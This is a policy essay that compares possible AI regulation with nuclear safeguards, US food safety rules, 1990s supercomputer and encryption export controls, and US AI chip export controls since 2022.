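Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb while it was a member in good standing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked its declared reactor fuel and found nothing missing, while Iraq secretly built enrichment plants elsewhere. One of its enrichment methods used large electromagnets. The Americans had abandoned this method as inefficient after the Second World War, and suppliers' export controls largely did not cover it.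 After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to make a bomb from the declared fuel, which the 1991 war cut short. The agency had been checking whether Iraq's declarations were correct, but not whether they were complete. In 1993 it began work on reforms that led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The protocol is voluntary, and 47 of the treaty's 191 member states had not brought it into force by mid-2025.

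In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco, stole centrifuge designs and took them home. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its bombs. Khan's network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea, until American and European authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in 2003. Even with the designs and years of purchases, Libya never got a working enrichment plant, and it gave up its programme that December. A thief who stole AI weights would have no such plant to build, because the weights are the finished product.

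Inspectors detected North Korea's undeclared plutonium work, but enforcement failed to stop the country from building a bomb. When they analysed samples in 1992, they found that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites. It froze its known plants under a deal with the United States in 1994, but expelled the inspectors when the deal collapsed in 2002. It left the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006.

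Iran may become another such case. Inspectors visited its sites almost daily until the Israeli and US bombing in June 2025. Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the IAEA cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. At 60% enrichment, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the agency does not know exactly where one declared enrichment plant is. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026. Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for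 the strikes. A government that had to list its data centres for foreign inspectors could have a similar worry.

### Are AI chips like uranium?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that a group of suppliers can withhold and that nobody can obtain elsewhere. How well the nuclear comparison holds depends on which property of chips one considers.

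Chips and fissile material are scarce for more similar reasons than the commentary suggests. Uranium ore is fairly common but the ability to enrich it is scarce, although the commentary describes nuclear technology as dependent on scarce raw materials. Likewise, silicon is abundant, but very few companies can make leading chips from it. The commentary is more convincing when it says that the present suppliers' dominance is temporary, because Chinese companies have strong incentives to catch up. It also cites the smuggling of Nvidia chips as evidence that even tight controls can be evaded.

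Chips' shorter useful life makes them easier to control than plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a state that gets enough for a bomb can keep it indefinitely. Companies usually expect to replace AI chips within about six years. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, a cluster that can complete one of this year's largest runs in 90 days would need 450 days for one of next year's. A country cut off from new chips would therefore fall behind even if it kept all its existing ones.

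Substitutes are a much bigger problem for AI controls than for nuclear ones. A bomb needs fissile material, and the IAEA's accounts cover all the practical kinds. An AI developer who can't buy the best chips can use a larger number of older ones, rent some abroad, or find a more efficient algorithm.

Chips are in one respect easier to count than uranium, because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, while uranium often moves through a plant as gas or powder. But a register of the world's AI chips would have to be accurate to about one in 500 to reveal that enough were missing for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. Chips also leave no radioactive dust for inspectors to find, and counting them doesn't show what they are computing, so proposals for treaties modelled on nuclear inspection also have to include a way to check that.

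Uranium is also easier to control than chips because civilian demand for it is narrower. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and most countries can do without their own enrichment plants. Almost every industry has some use for AI, so restrictions on chips hurt many more legitimate buyers, who will lobby against them or pay somebody to get around them.

AI Frontiers' other main objection is that a bomb's value is binary and AI's is continuous. Even one crude bomb changes a state's position in the world, whereas a crude AI model is only somewhat worse than what others have. The commentary concludes that a non-proliferation system would have no clear threshold to enforce, and that open models a little behind the frontier may be good enough for most military and criminal purposes.

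But the continuous value of AI is also a reason to think that partial controls are worth something. Halving the size of a state's first nuclear arsenal would achieve little, whereas keeping a rival's AI two years behind could matter a great deal in a military contest. The commentary accepts that export controls gain time, and says that the question is how to use it. Nuclear controls often worked by causing delay. They made Iraq use an inefficient method and Libya pay for parts it never managed to use, and both programmes ended before producing a bomb.

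Delay is worth less when the danger depends on what a model can do, not on how it compares with others. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, it doesn't become safer because better models exist. The compute needed for a given AI ability also falls as algorithms improve, so a regulator who wanted to keep that ability scarce would have to control smaller and smaller numbers of chips. By contrast, according to a passage Moore quotes, the IAEA still uses a figure of 25 kg of uranium-235 that dates from 1980.

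## Food: rules for a product almost anyone can make

Vaccine plants and fissile material are scarce, so a government can control both by watching a few producers. Food is nearly the opposite, because anyone with a stove can make it and most households do so without asking permission. The US government still regulates food in some detail, which shows that low barriers to production don't always defeat regulation. It mostly leaves home cooking alone and concentrates on businesses that sell to the public.

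### Who has to register and who gets inspected

Under a 2002 law, a business that makes, processes, packs or stores food for people in the United States generally has to register with the FDA. Registering is much easier than getting a vaccine licence, because the owner fills in an online form and no official has to approve the recipe or the building first. In July 2026 the agency asked businesses to register only when the law required it, because more of them were registering needlessly (FDA, 2026). The agency can suspend a facility's registration if its food is likely to cause serious harm, and the facility then has to stop selling.

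Private homes don't have to register with the FDA, even if people make food there, according to Penn State Extension's *Registration of Food Facilities* (2023). State "cottage food" laws let home cooks sell low-risk products such as bread and jam. Restaurants don't register either. States inspect restaurants and about half of food processing plants, according to the farming news site Agri-Pulse.

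A registered factory usually has to write a food safety plan. A peanut butter maker, for instance, would list the ways its product could hurt someone, such as *Salmonella* on the raw nuts, and choose a step to control each, such as roasting at a set temperature for a set time. It also has to keep records of the roasting and decide in advance what to do with a bad batch. The FDA doesn't approve the plan beforehand, but inspectors can ask to see it. Firms with food sales below roughly $1 million a year can usually send the FDA a short statement instead.

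The rules are stricter for the most dangerous products. Makers of canned vegetables must send the FDA their heating times and temperatures, because the bacteria that cause botulism can grow in an underheated can. A company must notify the agency 90 days before it sells a new infant formula.

Meat is the most tightly controlled food, and the Department of Agriculture regulates it. A slaughterhouse that sells across state lines can't operate without federal inspectors, who check the animals before slaughter and each carcass afterwards. The department can therefore stop a plant by withdrawing its inspectors. Inspection is practical partly because a huge number of farms send their animals to far fewer slaughterhouses. A farmer who kills a pig to feed their own family doesn't need an inspector.

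Other food businesses rarely see a federal inspector. The FDA counts about 204,000 registered food facilities, 129,000 of them abroad. According to *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, a 2025 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, the FDA must inspect about 17,000 high-risk American facilities at least every three years and 58,000 others at least every five years. It missed these targets every year from 2018 to 2023. In 2021, when the pandemic kept inspectors at home, it missed 49% of the high-risk facilities that were due and nearly 74% of the others.

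The FDA inspects foreign facilities even less often. It averaged 917 foreign inspections a year against a target of 19,200, and at that rate it would take 136 years to visit every foreign facility once. Each inspection costs about $38,700, so meeting the target would cost roughly $740 million a year. FDA officials told GAO that the target was unachievable.

Food regulation therefore depends heavily on companies checking themselves, and on officials finding out quickly when people get sick.

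### The lettuce recall of July 2026

In the summer of 2026 the parasite *Cyclospora*, which spreads through human faeces and can cause weeks of diarrhoea, caused its largest outbreak in US history. The FDA's *Investigation of Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026) dates the first illnesses to 22 June. By 16 July, officials knew of 1,644 infected people in five states who had eaten at the restaurant chain Taco Bell. Michigan reviewed the meals of 190 of them and found that 90% had eaten iceberg lettuce.

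That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since a lot of Taco Bell's dishes contain lettuce. But FDA investigators also traced the lettuce from restaurants where sick people had eaten to a single supplier, Taylor Farms de Mexico. Taco Bell agreed to stop using the supplier's lettuce. On 17 July the supplier took all its central Mexican iceberg lettuce off the US market and began a recall. It had shipped the recalled lettuce to at least 31 states since 29 June.

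No laboratory had found the parasite in the lettuce at that point, but interviews and tracing had provided enough evidence to act. The FDA announced a positive sample on 18 July and retracted it the next day as a false positive.

Infections peaked at more than 1,000 in one day, before the recall. By August they averaged fewer than two a day, according to ConsumerAffairs' *CDC declares massive Cyclospora outbreak over*. The official total still rose from 1,947 on 24 July to 12,883 when the outbreak ended on 11 September, largely because officials can take six weeks to link a patient to an outbreak. 570 people went to hospital and two died. CBS News' *Record-setting cyclospora outbreak is over, U.S. health officials declare* puts the worst previous year, 2019, at about 4,700 cases from all sources.

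The recall came 25 days after the first illness, when most of the victims were already sick. It stopped the product from doing more harm, but a good inspection might have prevented the outbreak. KSL's *Cyclospora found at Mexican farm linked to lettuce outbreak, FDA says* reports that the FDA's inspectors had not visited the site for more than seven years. When they did visit, they found the parasite in a wastewater tank and a drainage ditch, but couldn't determine how it had reached the lettuce. Taylor Farms' *Information Regarding Cyclospora and Recall* (2026) objects that the wastewater sample was taken outside the plant, more than three weeks after production had stopped.

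Inspections don't always prevent outbreaks either. In early 2025 FDA inspectors visited two plants belonging to ByHeart, an infant formula maker, and found no problems serious enough to force action. Later that year 48 babies who had drunk ByHeart's formula went to hospital with confirmed or probable botulism, according to the FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025). All survived. ByHeart recalled two batches on 8 November and everything else three days later. The FDA and its state partners then checked shops more than 4,000 times and found recalled formula still on the shelves at over 175 locations, in one case for more than three weeks.

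### Raw milk: a restricted food with willing buyers

Raw milk is milk that hasn't been pasteurised, or heated enough to kill germs. Federal rules have banned selling it across state lines for drinking since 1987, but each state decides whether to allow sales within its borders. Makers can sell raw-milk cheese across state lines if they age it for at least 60 days.

Any dairy farmer can supply raw milk, since pasteurising is an extra step. Some people prefer raw milk for its taste or because they think it is healthier. CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026) cites a survey in which 6.4% of respondents said they had consumed raw milk or cheese.

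Raw milk keeps making people ill. Straight Arrow's *E. coli outbreak that sickened multiple is tied to cheese* quotes a CDC count of 202 outbreaks and 2,645 illnesses from drinking raw milk between 1998 and 2018. *Idaho Health Officials Reveal Raw Milk Is Likely Source of Outbreaks* (Jacoby, 2026) reports another 60 illnesses in Idaho, where officials identified two producers. In September, *New E. coli outbreak linked to raw milk cheese* (Beach, 2026) reported an outbreak in which more than half of the patients were under five.

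A dispute over RAW FARM, a Californian dairy, shows how much a recall can depend on the producer's cooperation. Between September 2025 and February 2026, nine people in three states fell ill with closely related strains of *E. coli*. Their median age was two. Officials interviewed eight of them or their carers. All eight had consumed raw dairy products, and all seven who knew the brand named RAW FARM. If raw dairy were unrelated to the illnesses, and each patient had the survey's 6.4% chance of consuming some, the probability that all eight had done so would be 0.064^8, or about 3 in 10 billion. The probability is higher if some of the patients shared a household, but coincidence is still a poor explanation.

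In mid-March, the FDA asked RAW FARM to withdraw its cheese, and the company declined. Its president, Aaron McAfee, wanted "direct proof" and said that all 81 samples bought from shops had tested negative. The FDA asked again and got no reply, according to the FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of E. coli O157:H7* (2026). RAW FARM recalled the cheese on 2 April, 18 days after the FDA made the first refusal public.

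McAfee had a point about the laboratory evidence, since only one of the FDA's 19 cheese samples contained the bacterium, and it was a different strain from the one in the outbreak. But people had probably eaten most of the cheese from the relevant months before anyone could test it. *Raw Farm LLC cheese found to be cause of E. coli outbreak* (Beach, 2026) reports that inspectors also found badly maintained equipment and unsanitary handling.

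The FDA has been able to order food recalls since 2011, and Food Safety Magazine (2026) reports that members of Congress asked why the agency hadn't ordered one in this case.

So the restrictions have not stopped people from making or buying raw milk, but they have probably kept the market small. The lettuce outbreak made almost five times as many people ill as the CDC counted in 21 years of raw milk outbreaks. Lettuce did more harm because far more people eat it and one supplier's mistake can reach 31 states in under three weeks, not because it is the more dangerous food. Regulators therefore have good reason to worry more about large sellers than small ones.

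### What AI rules could borrow from food

A government could regulate large AI developers, and companies that run models for paying customers, much as it regulates food factories. They would have to register, write down how their models might cause serious harm and what they do about it, and keep records for inspectors. Someone who trains a small model at home would be treated like a home cook. Some AI laws already apply their strictest requirements only to models above a certain size.

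Rules like these could cover most ordinary use of AI even if the government didn't know about everyone who trains a model, because most people use models that a company hosts. Inspection should also be easier than it is for food, because there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could keep staff at each one, as the Department of Agriculture does at slaughterhouses.

But the food rules are lighter for small producers because they can't do much damage. A home cook's bad potato salad harms only the guests who eat it, and making enough for a million people takes a factory. An AI company with ten employees can publish a model's weights and have a million users a week later, all running it on their own hardware. So it would be a mistake to exempt AI companies because they have few staff or low sales. An exemption based on what the model can do would make more sense, though a regulator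 would have to test the model to find out.

Harm from an AI model would also be harder to trace. The lettuce investigators had patients who wanted help, laboratory samples and supply records. A company that hosts a model can keep comparable records of who asked it for what, but someone who runs a downloaded model need not keep any, and investigators usually can't tell which model wrote a fraudulent email. Raw milk is easier to trace because buyers who get sick can name the brand. Those buyers and their children also bear much of the risk. Someone who wants a model without safeguards in order to attack strangers is also a willing buyer, but the strangers bear the risk and the attacker won't report the harm.

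The biggest difference is in recall, which works for hosted models but not for copied weights. A model file does not spoil, so any copy a recall misses stays usable. A food recall can miss some of the product and still work, because food spoils or gets eaten. The last best-by date on the recalled bags of lettuce was 3 August, and any bags the recall missed soon became inedible.

For many kinds of harm, this doesn't matter much. If someone publishes a small model that gives bad legal advice, regulators can act against firms that sell the advice, and most users will move to a better model anyway. Americans accept far more harm than this from food. GAO cites a CDC estimate that foodborne illness sickens tens of millions of them a year and kills thousands, yet people still generally consider the food supply safe.

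Recall matters a great deal if one release could do very large harm. Suppose that developers publish 1,000 models a year and that ten of them each do $1 million of damage. Requiring a $100,000 licence for each model would cost $100 million to prevent $10 million of harm, so it would be better to let people publish and repair the damage afterwards. Suppose instead that each model has a one in 10,000 chance of helping someone start an epidemic that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is then $100 billion a year, and the same licence would be worth its cost even if it prevented only 1% of that harm.

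These numbers are invented, and Carpenter's doubts about estimating such risks apply to them. But they show that the case for copying food regulation depends mostly on how bad the worst release could be. If a release could be catastrophic, the government needs to check models before they are published, as it checks meat before sale. It could probably enforce this on companies that need tens of thousands of chips. If a few hundred chips were enough to train a catastrophic model, food regulation would be little help as a guide, because food regulators have never had to find every kitchen.

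## Earlier export controls on supercomputers and encryption

In the early 1990s, the United States required exporters to get a licence to sell a supercomputer to many countries, or to send almost any strong encryption program abroad. The rules were meant to keep foreign governments from getting technology that would help them build weapons or hide their messages, and they did not limit what Americans could make at home. Officials dropped most of the encryption controls in 2000, and by 2002 they had raised the speed threshold for licensing computers almost a thousandfold.

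### How officials defined a supercomputer

Scientists used supercomputers to design nuclear weapons, break codes and detect submarines. Starting in 1949, the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In 1984, when Japanese companies were beginning to compete in supercomputers, the United States made a separate agreement with Japan on exporting them. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, found few cases in which a hostile country had secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer during the Cold War.

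At first, the two governments kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced it with a measure called "composite theoretical performance", expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated this from a machine's design. They took the maximum number of operations its processors could do per second and adjusted for the length of the numbers involved, so that an operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full and one on 32-bit numbers counted as two thirds. An exporter could therefore work out whether a machine needed a licence without running a program on it. But the measure took little account of how fast the machine could move data, which often matters more than processor speed.

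The first limit was 195 MTOPS, and it soon applied to ordinary products. In February 1993, a Silicon Graphics employee complained to President Clinton that the company's workstations (powerful desktop computers for engineers) exceeded the limit.

From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes four tiers, from close allies, who needed no licence, to countries such as Iran and North Korea, which could buy almost nothing. The limits below from 1996 onwards are for tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

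| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | A number replaced the list of named machines |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Workstations had begun to exceed the old limit |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | The Stanford study expected machines of about 7,500 to be uncontrollable by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Rapid progress in the computer industry |
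| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Forecasts of faster mass-market processors |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Makers expected to sell a 26,000 MTOPS machine widely in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Clinton saw no meaningful standard left and wanted Congress to repeal the controls |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Makers expected to sell servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors |
| 2006 | New unit, weighted teraflops | MTOPS no longer ranked machines reliably |

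The new unit counts additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. It gives three times as much weight to vector processors, a specialised type that mass-market computers lacked, partly to separate supercomputers from other computers again. The countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, approved the unit in December 2005, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) describes it as the measure the United States was using by June 2006. Wassenaar is weaker than CoCom was, because each member decides for itself what to export and cannot block another's sales, as CoCom members could.

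### Apple's "weapon"

Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, on 31 August 1999. TechJunkie rates the 450 MHz version at 2,775 MTOPS, which put it above the limit for military buyers in tier 3. Apple used this in an advert. *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4*, published by Tom's Hardware, quotes the advert's claim that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon for the first time in history, and says that the Pentagon banned sales in 50 countries.

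Under the rules McLoughlin and Fergusson describe, Apple needed a licence to sell the machine to a military buyer in tier 3. For a civilian buyer there, it only had to notify the Commerce Department and could go ahead unless an agency objected within ten days, so "banned" looks too strong. The government had announced higher limits a month before the launch, but Congress had required it to wait six months before raising the level for these notices. Because of that delay, a consumer product met the definition of a supercomputer for a few months.

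The export limits would have covered many more computers if they had stayed the same. A typical new desktop in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second), thirty to sixty times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1992.

### Clusters of ordinary computers

A buyer could also get around the limit by joining many small computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective for this reason. People had already built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts on general sale, while the limit for a single machine was 28,000. The fastest mass-market processor in August 2000 was rated at 3,000 to 4,000, so about twenty of them would add up to 70,000. One Indian facility advertised such a design even though the facility was on the American list of buyers who might divert technology to weapons programmes.

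A cluster isn't always a good substitute for a supercomputer, though. Goodman and colleagues explain that the networks between workstations were ten to a hundred times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer. This hardly matters when each computer can work on its own part of the problem, as when a film studio has each one draw a separate frame, but it matters a great deal in weather forecasting, where the computers have to keep exchanging results. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory also told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one.

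The government never settled how much clusters weakened the controls. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the State Department thought that clusters had made exports of fast computers impossible to control, while a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters could not match a stand-alone machine. Both could be right, since clusters might match a stand-alone machine for some uses but not others.

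Export restrictions can push a country to develop a substitute, as happened in India. In 1986 India installed an American Cray supercomputer at its weather bureau, under safeguards that denied other scientists access. Frustrated by those conditions and by the price of foreign machines, Indian engineers built their own. Their 1992 Param 8600 combined 64 commercially available Western processors and reached 1.5 billion operations a second. Within three years, India had exported Param machines to Canada, Germany and other countries.

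### When a hardware control can work

Goodman and colleagues argue that a control on supercomputers makes sense only if an important military task needs a very fast computer, a hostile country could carry out that task without the control, and the computers have features that let a government control them. The limit must be higher than the speed of the best machine that the government can't control, and lower than the speed that the task requires. In mid-1995 they estimated that the best uncontrollable machine ran at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of important military applications started at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at 10,000, so there was still room to set a limit.

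The gap between the speed a particular task needs and the speed of uncontrollable machines tends to close, because the machines get faster and better algorithms reduce the speed needed. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray of only 958 MTOPS, so by 1995 anyone could buy enough computing power to repeat the design work, although building the aircraft required much more than that. The control stays useful only if new tasks keep appearing that need still faster machines. In a second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded that controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

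According to the 1995 study, a machine is easier to control if it is big, expensive and new, if there are few of them, if the maker sells and installs each one itself, and if the buyer can't easily add processors later. Companies thought they could keep track of between 200 and several thousand machines. A Cray met most of these conditions, but a workstation met hardly any, because dealers sold it in large numbers, owners could upgrade it, and a second-hand market developed about two years after launch.

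Even large computers sometimes got past the controls. Russia evaded the licence rules to get 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory. After two years of negotiation, it agreed to move them to a new commercial computing centre in the same town. A Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military institute without a licence, and the computer came back to the United States in 1997. By January 2002, American inspectors had a backlog of about 700 visits to check how foreign buyers were using their machines.

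The auditors were not convinced that technology had overwhelmed the controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) objected that the 1995 study had too little evidence that the machines were uncontrollable, and GAO's *Export Controls* testimony to Congress added that American makers had reported no tier 3 sales lost to foreign competitors. But the Bureau of Export Administration, which ran the controls, said the study had correctly predicted that machines above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997.

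The later increases look less justified. The government justified the 2002 limit by saying that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 Itanium processors. GAO asked the companies and found that only Unisys was making one, and that some of the others had no plans to. The forecast had come from the industry, which had asked for the higher limit. In August 2000, the President's report to Congress mentioned only 22 of at least 172 military uses for computers below the new limit. The old limits probably could not have lasted, but the government also seems to have raised them sooner than it had to.

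### Encryption: a control on software

An encryption program scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department listed most of these programs as munitions, along with tanks and missiles, and exporting one without a licence could be a crime. Companies could usually get permission to export weak versions with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys that American customers could use would take 2^88 times as long to search. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took eight days to find a 40-bit key used by Netscape's web browser, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

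In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, wrote a free encryption program called PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"). Friends posted it on the internet and on electronic bulletin boards, and people in other countries soon had copies. Volunteers abroad helped write a stronger version and released it outside the United States in 1992, so nobody had to export it. Customs investigators spent almost three years on Zimmermann's case before prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without charging anyone.

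The rules also treated printed code and code on disk differently. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook that contained encryption programs, but refused permission for a floppy disk with the same programs on it. PGP's supporters used this gap in 1997, when they shipped the source code of a new version to Europe as printed books of more than 6,000 pages in total. Volunteers there scanned the pages and rebuilt the working program.

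### Bernstein and code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department said he needed a licence to publish the program and, at first, the paper too. Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech, and that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring people to get permission before they speak.

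The government replied that it was regulating what the code does, not what it expresses, since a program encrypts messages whether or not anyone reads its code. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein three times between 1996 and 1997, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It objected to the licensing system because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and courts could not review their refusals. The majority did not rule out a narrower system with proper safeguards, and it did not decide whether compiled code, which only computers can easily read, is also speech.

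The ruling is well known but has limited legal force, because the appeals court withdrew it a few months later so that a larger panel could hear the case. The government changed the export rules before that hearing, and a judge dismissed what was left of the suit in 2003. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export rules.

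### The relaxation of 2000

The government had loosened its controls on encryption in stages. In 1996 it moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. It also allowed companies to export encryption with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. By then, companies in dozens of other countries were selling encryption. More than half the members of the House of Representatives soon backed a bill to end most of the controls.

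Under new rules in January 2000, companies could sell consumer encryption products of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review. Anyone could post source code publicly after telling the government where it was. Sales to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, stayed illegal.

Because Netscape and other large companies obeyed the encryption controls and gave foreign customers weak software for years, far fewer ordinary people used strong encryption than could have. But anyone with a strong reason to hide something could download PGP. In 2015, after the rules had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-strength keys and that attackers could exploit this.

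### How AI chips differ

The two cases suggest a rough rule that controls on hardware can last while the hardware remains distinct from mass-market goods, and controls on software fail once copies are in circulation. Lawsuits and lobbying helped to end the encryption controls, but even if the government had won every case, it could not have recalled the copies of PGP that people already had.

By the criteria listed in the Stanford study, a single AI chip resembles a workstation more than a Cray supercomputer. The chip is small, its owner can resell it or add more, and millions of such chips exist. The case for controlling AI chips depends on who makes them and how many a developer needs.

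A few American companies dominated microprocessors in the 1990s too, but they sold the same processors for offices and homes. The government could hardly have kept those processors from China without also cutting off ordinary computers. The most powerful AI chips go mainly into data centres, so a government can restrict them without restricting laptops. Fewer companies can make them, and nearly all of those companies depend on TSMC's factories. The separation from consumer chips isn't perfect, because AI chips share much of their design with graphics cards for video games. Since 2022, the United States has again had to define by performance which chips it restricts.

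About twenty good processors were enough to exceed the limit of 2000, while a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. A country that could get only chips a tenth as fast would need 320,000 of them and, if each drew as much power as an H100, around 400 megawatts. The chips in a training run also exchange results constantly, so the work is usually more like weather forecasting than drawing film frames, and slow connections waste much of the chips' speed. But clustering is still a good way around a control on smaller models, because a developer who needs only 320 chips is much closer to the position of the university groups that built clusters in the 1990s.

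Model weights are more like PGP, but they are harder to produce. Nobody can train a frontier model on a home computer, which was all Zimmermann needed to write the first version of PGP, so officials have a chance to act before the weights exist. A developer who needed a licence to release weights might challenge the requirement on the same grounds as Bernstein, although weights are harder to describe as speech because people can't read them. Once the developer has published the weights, officials are in much the same position as the customs investigators were with PGP.

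## United States controls on AI chips since 2022

The United States restricts AI chips to keep China from using them for military purposes and to stay ahead in AI, which are much the same reasons it once restricted supercomputers. In late August 2022 the government sent Nvidia and AMD notices limiting their exports. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a general rule. According to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), the rule covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and exports that would help China make chips or build supercomputers. BIS has changed the rules every year since.

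The rules restrict the supply of chips, not what anyone may train, so they control model production in China only to the extent that Chinese developers can't get enough chips some other way.

### How the rules define an AI chip

The 2022 rule restricted chips based on both their arithmetic speed and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with two models for China, the A800 and H800, which had slower connections than the A100 and H100 but roughly the same arithmetic speed. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in a year, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

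In October 2023 BIS replaced the old test with a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × length of the numbers in bits

An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,840. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Under the limits listed in Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), the strictest category includes any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" (roughly TPP per square millimetre of chip) of at least 5.92. BIS added the density test so that a company couldn't replace one restricted chip with several small ones. A second category starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density.

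The 2023 rule also extended licensing to countries such as Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because BIS had seen Chinese companies getting restricted goods through other countries (Mondaq, *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). BIS began to require a licence for chips going to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

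Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. It has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, with a TPP of roughly 2,370, just under the 2,400 limit. But Nvidia gave it very fast memory, which matters a lot when a finished model answers requests, because the chip has to keep reading the weights. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than an H100 for that work. Like MTOPS in the 1990s, TPP barely reflects how fast a chip can move data. By April 2025 Chinese customers had bought about 1.5 million H20s, which together had the arithmetic capacity of 224,000 H100s.

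### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to regulate AI chip exports worldwide through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country except 18 allies and partners. Other countries not under an arms embargo could receive only a limited number of chips, though small orders did not need a licence.

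The rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). It excluded open-weight models, so a company could have avoided the requirement by publishing its weights.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Shortly before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS formally repealed it only in November 2026, so the control on weights was in the regulations for almost two years without having any effect.

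The long gap also left some companies unsure whether the older rules still required a licence to sell chips to Chinese-owned firms outside China. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that they did, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports.

### The H20 ban and the H200 licences

In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20, which in practice stopped sales. It lifted the restriction in July, but China's government then restricted imports of the chip, so sales did not resume as before. The Congressional Research Service reports that some members of Congress objected to President Trump negotiating export controls with China, and that some former officials objected to trading security decisions for concessions or revenue.

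In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Until then, BIS had presumed it would refuse licences for these exports. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below a set limit.

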